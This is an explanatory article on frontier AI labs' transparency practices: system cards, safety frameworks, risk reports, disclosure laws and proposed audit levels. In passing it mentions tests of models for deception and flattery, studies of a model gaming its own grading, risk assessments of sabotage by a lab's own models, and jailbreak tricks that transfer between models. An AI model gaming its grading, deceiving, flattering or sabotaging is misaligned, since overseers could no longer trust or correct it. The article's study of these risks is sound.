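# Transparency norms in frontier AI labs: technical papers and safety risk disclosures as a governance tool

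## What AI labs publish about their models, and how the practice began

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They publish how a new model scores on mathematics problems, how much it would help someone trying to make a pathogen, what filters they put around it and, much less often, what data it was trained on. Until 2026 they published nearly all of this by choice, but laws in a few places now require part of it.

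A transparency norm is a shared expectation that labs publish certain information, and labs that don't risk damage to their reputation, lost business or legal penalties. Such norms are appealing as a governance tool because a lab knows far more about its models than its customers or potential regulators do, and publication is an easy way to narrow that gap. How much the gap narrows depends on what the documents cover, what they leave out and who can see them.

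### The documents

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method or finding, ideally with enough detail for others to repeat the work | When the research is complete and the lab permits publication | Other researchers |
| Technical report | How a lab built a particular model and how the model performs | With the model or soon after | Researchers, software developers, competitors |
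| System card (at some labs, model card) | One model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards | Usually on release | Customers, journalists, safety researchers, officials |
| Safety framework | A standing policy: which capabilities the lab treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds them | Once, then in revised versions | Governments, outside experts, the lab's own staff |
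| Risk report | The lab's argument about how large the risk from its models is, unreleased ones included | Every few months | Governments, outside experts |
| Incident disclosure | An account of an event in which a model caused harm or escaped its limits, or of a failed safeguard | After the event, sometimes long after | Authorities, affected users, other labs |

The boundary between technical reports and system cards is loose in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card at the back. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, treats the two as companions, with the card giving the main facts and the longer report covering training and capabilities.

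System cards have grown a lot since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five developers, lists the contents of OpenAI's card for GPT-5: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) by several outside organisations, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity stress tests, and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 also has studies of the model's internal workings, investigations of how it games its own grading, and an assessment of its welfare.

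A safety framework covers a developer's models in general and is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models with that ability, Anthropic promises automatic filters called classifiers, vetting of the users it exempts from them, bounties for outsiders who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model. Another threshold covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in pace for reasons plausibly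 tied to automation. Testers can use biology tasks to help assess the weapons threshold, but the research threshold requires Anthropic to make a judgement about its own company and the whole field.

Risk reports are the newest kind of document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains what it adds to the company's system cards. A system card assesses one model's capabilities at release, while the risk report covers all of Anthropic's activities, including models that run only inside the company, and weighs safeguards as well as capabilities. For each of four dangers, the company considers how the harm could come about, which models matter, what they can do, what could prevent it and how much risk remains. It assesses the remaining risk in two ways, first as the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, and then as the risk the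 world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its own models, and from help with known chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. It did not attach probabilities to these ratings that a reader could check later.

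Incident disclosures have no settled format, and some appear inside longer documents, such as Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and retrospectively lowered its assessment of its position on non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

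### Who gets to see what

Everything in the table can reach the public, but labs also disclose information privately to governments and to examiners they choose. Many transparency disputes are about which of these audiences should receive a given fact.

Governments mostly receive access to models before release. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their systems in advance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Testing has since become more regular in the United States. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation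 now has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The public learns what officials find only if the agency or the lab releases it.

A third-party assessment is an examination of a lab's models or practices by people outside the lab. Labs usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public rarely sees the terms. The lab can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the findings are published.

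The depth of access varies too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the information an examiner might need into levels. At the minimal level, a lab shares the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), a list of its safeguards and the topics it excluded from the training data. At a deeper level, it also shares details such as the model's running settings and non-public tool configurations. Anthropic has written outside review into its policy. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

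A lab can serve these audiences with one document by redacting it, giving a reviewer the full text and everyone else a version with passages removed. Anthropic's policy allows redactions that protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. The public version of its February risk report shows only the heading of one appendix.

### From research papers to risk reports

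The frontier labs grew out of a research field in which people routinely published their methods. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count (175 billion) and its mix of training data. Other groups could check the work and build on it. These papers had no standard place for discussing dangers, although OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 for some months in 2019 over fears of misuse.

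Safety documents take their form from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal that addressed discrimination rather than safety. The group, mostly at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019. Companies had already put commercial face-analysis systems to use when researchers found that the systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Machine learning had no counterpart to the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply with their parts, or to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement, in place since 1998, for clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

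Mitchell and colleagues suggested releasing every model with a one- or two-page record. It would have nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important section was the results, which would be reported separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as women of a certain age. They hoped the readers would range from software developers choosing between models to people seeking redress for a decision that a model had affected.

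Model cards became widely used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 of them and found that a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. By then Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offered a web tool for writing cards.

System cards followed in February 2022, when Meta introduced the term for a document about a whole product that combines several models with other software. A card could show step by step how the system processed an input, for example to rank posts. OpenAI soon used system cards to report risks. In April 2022 it began previewing its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022) and accompanied the preview with a summary of "initial findings on potential risks". The AI Incident Database preserves the summary's opening. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's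 exam scores, safety findings and admitted weaknesses in one publication. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, that combination influenced later reporting across the industry.

Up to this point a lab that published nothing broke no promise. That changed in July 2023, when seven US companies accepted a set of eight commitments from the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), concerns publication. The companies would publish a report for every significant new public release, containing:

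- the safety evaluations they had conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to disclose them;
- limitations in performance that bear on how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as unfairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for release.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. Companies had to report on a model only once they released it publicly, so they could use one internally without reporting on it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

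Safety frameworks began two months later, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits Anthropic as the first company to publish such a document. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts these three as the only detailed policies that existed before governments asked for them.

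Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text from the official announcement. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they had chosen them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

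Under the Seoul text, signatories would also report publicly on how they were carrying out their other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or expose business secrets out of proportion to what the public would gain. Signatories would give trusted parties, including their home governments, the details that were too sensitive to publish. They would also explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing their models and their compliance. Each signatory decides for itself when an exception applies, and the text names no body that could overrule it.

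Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, bringing the number to twenty (MLex, 2025). A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise count twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025, and they add that most risk management was still voluntary. Frameworks also change often. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, its framework reached its ninth version in July 2026, and the company now also maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

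Anthropic piloted the risk report in 2025 with one on sabotage by its models, and made the reports a regular requirement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page August edition disclosed that the company had developed, but not released, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A system card would not have disclosed this, because a card normally comes with a release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but came to think that the company was revealing a lot, some of it alarming, "that it did not have to disclose". His praise assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst. GovAI's analysts also welcome the reports and hope other labs will copy them, but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

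### How the contents came apart

Older research papers reported the method, data and results together, because a result means little to scientists who can't see how it was produced. AI labs now treat capability results, safety results and training details differently. Capability results help sell a model, so labs have good reason to publish them. In the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul text of 2024, labs promised to publish safety results. Neither document covers training details, which are useful mainly to competitors.

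The model card proposal had already allowed developers to withhold some training details. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that information on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case a minimal description would do. They also wrote that a card should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. These exceptions were reasonable for a two-page record meant to get companies to publish error rates, but frontier labs later used them extensively. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives dozens of exam and benchmark scores but does not disclose the model's size, dataset or training method.

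Within a few months, Meta also began to disclose less. NTIA compared Meta's model card for the language model LLaMA, from March 2023, with the one for Llama 2 that July. The first broke the training data down by source, including 67 per cent from a filtered collection of web pages and 4.5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. The second described the data only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", with none from Meta's own products. Llama 2 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, even though Meta disclosed less about the data used to train it.

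OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows how uneven disclosure can be within a single document. OpenAI described in detail how it built a filter for sexual imagery, gave accuracy figures for each stage of cleaning the filter's data, and reported that about 3,500 images from an early trial contained public figures. It devoted one sentence to the origin of the image generator's training pictures, which it said came from a combination of public and licensed sources.

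Some leading labs publish long safety sections and almost nothing about training, but this is not the general pattern in AI documentation. Other developers leave out more about safety than about training, so commercial secrecy does not explain every gap. BigScience, an open research project, published the specific sources of the training data for its language model BLOOMZ. Google's card for Gemini 3 has sections on training data and architecture, according to the *AI Transparency Atlas*. In that review's sample of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in over 90 per cent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

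The omission matters for safety as well as for science. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* would give examiners, even at the minimal level of access, a list of the topics a lab removed from the training data, because those removals affect what a model could have learned about subjects such as pathogens. NTIA also pointed out that when a card has little information on a subject, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer is hiding something or does not know.

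Some people see disclosure as the right first step in governing AI, because it requires relatively little of companies and gives governments the knowledge they need before writing stricter rules. Critics reply that disclosure fails without outside checks, since the labs choose what to report and readers cannot verify it. People also disagree about how much labs should publish. Some want much more, including training data and methods, while others fear that the detail would help competitors or people who intend harm.

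## The case for disclosure as the first step in governing AI

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models, and asked three experts to help the state find another approach. The following June, their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a principle of "trust but verify". Developers, who know the technology best, would publish how they manage its risks, and outsiders would check what they published.

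Others reached similar positions from different starting points. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed its own disclosure law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation and was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, drafted a federal disclosure law that autumn. California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, then published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, with Singer as lead writer.

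Advocates of disclosure as a first step all start from the fact that labs know more about their models than governments do. A government that writes detailed safety rules without that knowledge may well target the wrong risks, and bad rules are hard to undo. These advocates would therefore have labs publish first, and leave stricter rules until lawmakers have the evidence to write them well.

### What labs know and governments don't

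Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with Ball about SB 1047, made the same point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They observed that the most advanced research increasingly takes place inside a few companies that rarely publish it. An uninformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when the danger called for a response. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought a company could conceivably build a system of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, known only to its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials.

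Bommasani and colleagues support the claim with examples from two industries in which companies hid what they knew about the harm their products caused. Tobacco companies' private research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and they note that many have asked for transparency themselves. They argue that a government overseeing such companies depends on information that the companies have commercial reasons to withhold.

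A lab can disclose only what it knows, though, so disclosure leaves the public with the lab's blind spots. Bommasani and colleagues think developers alone can't adequately understand such a new and fast-moving technology, so they want outside researchers to study the models as well.

### Why not write detailed rules now?

An earlier edition of the international safety report that Yoshua Bengio leads described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

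Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed future models might help people make biological weapons or might themselves act dangerously, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thought laws written then could easily have created pointless compliance work while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic's 2025 proposal adds that methods for testing models go out of date within months. A law that named particular tests would soon require labs to run obsolete ones.

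Ball gave a more concrete example in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. AI developers want models that can pick up new skills on the job, such as operating a digger they have never seen before. They might do this by giving a model a much larger working memory, in which case Ball thinks governance would not need to change much. Or they might build a model that continually rewrites its own parameters as it learns. The risks would then be quite different, because the model in use would no longer be the model the lab tested. Ball doesn't want legislators to commit to either scenario.

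He also worries that once an agency exists to oversee catastrophic risks, teachers' unions, actors or therapists might want to turn its powers against AI systems that threaten their jobs. He thinks that some such job protections may be worth having, but that society should choose them deliberately. A disclosure rule gives these groups less power to capture than licensing would.

These arguments are weaker where the threat is well defined. Ball supports early action against the threat from quantum computers, because mathematicians have very good reason to think that such machines could break current encryption, and engineers know what kind of replacement to build. He also favours early work on biosecurity and cybersecurity defences.

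Ball worries mainly about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. Bommasani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from it, that governments can lock in a bad outcome by waiting just as they can by regulating. Their example is the early internet, which engineers designed for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them. Morris was convicted, but the network's weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial they were very hard to remove.

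Disclosure appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is because a government can require it early without dictating how labs build or test models. If the requirement turns out to be unnecessary, the main loss is some paperwork. Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation, which was reason enough for both to support it despite their different views of the danger.

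### What labs would publish, and what it would be good for

Anthropic's proposal would cover only the largest developers. It suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in spending on research or capital. Each company would publish a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and the danger of a model acting on its own against its developer's intentions. It would certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card whenever it deployed a new model. The proposal's full text would also require each company to name an officer responsible for compliance and keep old versions of its safety framework for at least five years. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it.

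The lab would still choose its own tests and safeguards. Ball takes the same approach in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, arguing that developers should manage frontier risks themselves "and tell the public how they are doing so". Under his bill, companies that spend heavily on AI research would disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks, and companies with many users would disclose how they intend their models to behave, including towards children. A firm such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system, would have to make only the first disclosure. In exchange, states would lose the power to pass certain kinds of AI law for three years, including disclosure laws of their own.

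Bommasani and colleagues expect governments to use the information in three ways. Officials who buy AI systems can learn what they are buying. Legislators can see whether labs' own precautions are adequate before deciding whether to require more. Agencies with small budgets can focus enforcement on the companies whose conduct looks worst. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Brass and colleagues, 2024) adds that labs would make better decisions about their own risks if they reported safety-critical information to one another as well as to governments.

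Publication can also give early warning. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards tied to its weapons threshold. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI warned in April that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, a sign that within months a version might be able to cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten. Bommasani and colleagues cited all these documents when they told California that the evidence of risk had grown.

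This is the best evidence that disclosure can work as its supporters hope. Labs published warnings, one of the warnings came true, and a group advising a government used them. But the notice was short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after its warning, and California did not have its law until the end of September. The warnings also came from tests that the labs had chosen to run, so a lab that tested less would have had less to report.

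Advocates of disclosure also claim that outsiders will find mistakes a lab has missed. Ball and Kokotajlo want labs to publish their safety cases (arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe) with sensitive passages redacted. No regulator would have to approve them. Scientists outside the lab could look for weak steps in the argument and send in objections, much as programmers find flaws in software whose code is public. If labs also published how they intend their models to behave, users could tell a malfunction from a design choice, and researchers could collect examples of malfunctions.

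One lab's disclosure may help others as well. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for getting around one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so a flaw found in one may need fixing in several. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the idea much further. Its author, who had just run a public assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, thinks fully open research would make rules for AI far easier to set and enforce. The author complains that outside evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public.

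Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure would burden labs little, because they already produce much of this information for their own use. Publishing what competitors already know gives away little, and labs could send commercial secrets to the government alone. They accept that transparency can conflict with security, trade secrets and innovation, but think the AI industry is so far from the best balance that it could disclose more with little or no harm to any of the three. Ball likewise points out that most frontier developers already write the documents his bill would require. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, approves of SB 53 from a free-market standpoint because the law leaves companies room to experiment.

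Disclosure laws also place little burden on large labs because they require what the labs already do. Anthropic described its proposed framework as akin to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Such a law would at first change little about these companies' behaviour. Anthropic answers that companies could no longer withdraw these disclosures as their models became more powerful, which is a real gain if competition would otherwise push them to publish less. Still, a large lab loses very little by supporting such a law. Several supporters of the approach have since joined the industry. According to Carnegie's contributor notes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic and Ball now works at OpenAI, both having moved after they completed their work for Carnegie.

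### Would disclosure spread by itself?

Bommasani and colleagues predict that if labs publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, everyone will see which company is doing less than the others, and that company will attract scrutiny. They call the result a "race to the top". Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used the same phrase when supporting a federal transparency bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

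In one economic model, nearly every company discloses even though no law requires it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the idea separately in 1981. A seller knows the quality of its product and buyers don't. The seller may stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers expect a seller with good news to share it, so they treat silence as bad news.

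Suppose four labs have safety quality of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers pay for safety, and they value a silent lab at the average quality of all the silent labs. If nobody discloses, that average is 50. The lab at 80 does better by publishing its true quality, which lowers the average of the remaining three to 40. The lab at 60 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average to 30, so the lab at 40 publishes too. Only the worst lab stays silent, and it gains nothing by doing so because customers correctly value it at 20.

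Disclosure usually has some downside for a lab, and the result is sensitive to how large that downside is. The table shows what each lab chooses once every better lab has disclosed.

| Lab's safety quality | Value if silent | Value if it discloses for free | Value if disclosing costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

If disclosure costs 15, the labs at 80 and 60 still disclose. The lab at 40 would end up with 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent and the process stops there. Customers now value both silent labs at 30, which overvalues the lab at 20 and undervalues the lab at 40. The worst lab is better off than when disclosure was free, and the public can no longer tell it apart from a lab twice as safe. The lab at 40 would also disclose if the cost fell below 10, and no lab would disclose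 if the cost rose above 30.

A real lab stands to lose far more from publishing a report than the time it takes to write it. The report may help competitors or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation told Bloomberg Government that the federal transparency bill looked more like a way to create "further avenues for litigation" than a transparency measure. Bommasani and colleagues expect labs with sound, independently verified practices to face less litigation, and those with suspect practices to face more. If they are right, publishing is riskiest for the labs with the most to hide, and voluntary disclosure would stop even earlier than in the example.

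The model also depends on buyers being able to check sellers' claims, which is only partly possible for AI. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a public benchmark, but outsiders can't readily check how well a lab protects its models from theft or how an unreleased model behaved in testing. Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements would help only when someone uncovers a lie.

It is even more doubtful that customers will pay for the kind of safety at issue. A company choosing a coding assistant has good reason to care whether the assistant deletes its files, but much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the harm would fall almost entirely on other people. Governments, insurers and the lab's own employees may care more, but the market pressure in the economic model comes from buyers.

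Finally, readers have to notice when a lab hasn't disclosed something and know why. They can easily see that a newly released model has no system card, but not that a lab has published nothing about a model they have never heard of. Even with a released model, as NTIA noted, gaps in the model card may reflect the lab's ignorance as easily as concealment. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this sort of uncertainty lets sellers with bad news hide among sellers with no news. In AI, it also gives labs a reason to avoid tests, because a lab that hasn't run a test has no results to conceal.

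The 1981 result therefore gives some reason to expect the safest labs to publish, but much less to expect the others to follow. Anthropic and Ball both propose a legal requirement, which suggests they doubt disclosure would spread without one.

### Evidence-gathering as a reason to wait

The main objection to starting with disclosure is that a government can keep collecting evidence indefinitely. Tobacco companies took advantage of this by supporting research organisations that called for more studies, which gave the impression of a scientific controversy long after the link with cancer was well established. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could publish every document the law required and argue each year that the evidence was still incomplete.

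Delay may do harm even when everyone is sincere. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, argued that a government that waits until a risk is plainly visible may not have time to build the institutions to deal with it. Rules passed a little early could be tried out and revised each year, and because AI will keep changing, waiting may never bring clarity. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports a similar fear that companies may not have time to prepare adequate safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recall that the United States took nearly a decade to require seat belts in new cars after Volvo introduced the modern design in 1959, and say that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quotes Bommasani and colleagues' finding that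 the evidence of danger has grown, and argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

Ball replies that people should be more confident in a forecast before they turn it into law. He is willing to bet his own money on his view of AI's future, but if he is only 60 or 70 per cent sure of it, he doesn't want to impose policies on millions of people who may disagree. He thinks democratic governments are meant to react to events, and that people on all sides of the debate trust their intuitions too much.

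Ball's own record suggests that someone who holds this view can change course quickly. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Within about a month of the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. After using it, he concluded that serious risks might be closer than he had thought, and he later supported SB 53. But he changed his mind because he tried a publicly available model, and nobody outside a lab can try a model that the lab keeps for itself.

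Bommasani and colleagues, like Carnegie, instead argue that disclosure should be the first of several measures. They discuss the danger of "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of openness replaces substantive change, and recommend that governments decide in advance how they will analyse the information and base later decisions on it. Carnegie calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says that California still needs stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. Amodei, who supported disclosure laws in 2025, has since called for binding rules.

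This answers the objection only if somebody decides what would count as enough evidence. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic says that disclosure could help policymakers determine whether further regulation is warranted, but it names no finding that would settle the matter. Under Ball's bill, states would regain their powers three years after enactment, whatever the disclosures had shown. Without an agreed test, legislators can cite a lab's warning that its next model may be dangerous either as grounds for a new law or as proof that the present one is working.

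## The case that disclosure fails without outside checks

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to trust but verify, and lawmakers have so far done more to require disclosures than to have them verified. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept similar duties. The developer still decides what its framework contains, runs the tests and judges whether it has passed. Critics think no lab can do all three jobs credibly, and that the public can't rely on a lab's documents until someone with no stake in the result has checked them.

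### Labs as their own examiners

The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. It argues that a lab has more to gain from a model's release than anyone else, yet the same lab defines what "safe enough" means and decides whether the model meets that definition (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

Gallagher thinks disclosure can fail even when no one is careless or dishonest. Suppose a lab has promised to hold back any model that crosses a capability threshold. The staff who test a new model know that finding it has crossed the threshold would stop their employer from selling it, and may cost months of revenue while competitors carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack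 relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He may well be right, but someone who reads only the published result can't tell whether a decision was reasonable or merely convenient.

Labs also interpret their own rules. In February 2026, OpenAI and two outside commentators disagreed about whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. No independent party had the authority to settle the question before the release.

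Brundage and colleagues give two further reasons for outside checks, which would apply even to a lab under no commercial pressure. Close-knit teams tend to stop voicing doubts about their shared work, so a lab can be sincerely wrong about its own model. And publishing some of the most important facts, such as exactly how a safeguard works, could help attackers. This is a problem for Ball and Kokotajlo's idea that outside scientists could look for weak steps in a redacted safety case, because the weak step may be in a redacted passage. Brundage and colleagues would rather experts read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as a warning of what can happen when regulators defer too much to a manufacturer's own certification.

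Gallagher agrees that self-evaluation is broken but thinks auditors alone won't fix it, because they would be checking labs against standards the labs wrote. Anthropic, for example, wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, and Gallagher expects an auditor would find the company in compliance because the framework is so easy to meet. In American accounting, by contrast, a nonprofit board of specialists writes the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods. Gallagher accepts Ball's point that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either.

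### What an auditor would see

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for outside checks in January 2026. Its 48 authors include Ball and Bommasani, so support for disclosure and support for auditing overlap a good deal, though authors didn't have to endorse every claim.

The plan would have auditors examine a whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A lab's main chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The lab may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that each pass their tests may be dangerous in combination. The lab may also protect its public service well but its stored model parameters badly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

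The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. At each successive level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning, with the option of switching off some filters; selected internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled probing reveals; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
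| 2, moderate: months | Some of the model's internal workings; unredacted safety cases; samples of training logs; records of release decisions; staff from several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable tests; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high: years | All models, training data and computing records; major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
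| 4, very high: continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, with several independent teams at work | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no designer of the checks has thought of |

The most important change is from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding covers one model, and much of the information supporting it comes from the lab. A level 2 auditor would rerun some of the lab's own tests and could report that the lab followed its release procedure.

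Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the time of writing, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if serious investment began soon. The audits they recommend for now would therefore catch sloppiness and exaggeration but probably not deliberate deception by a lab.

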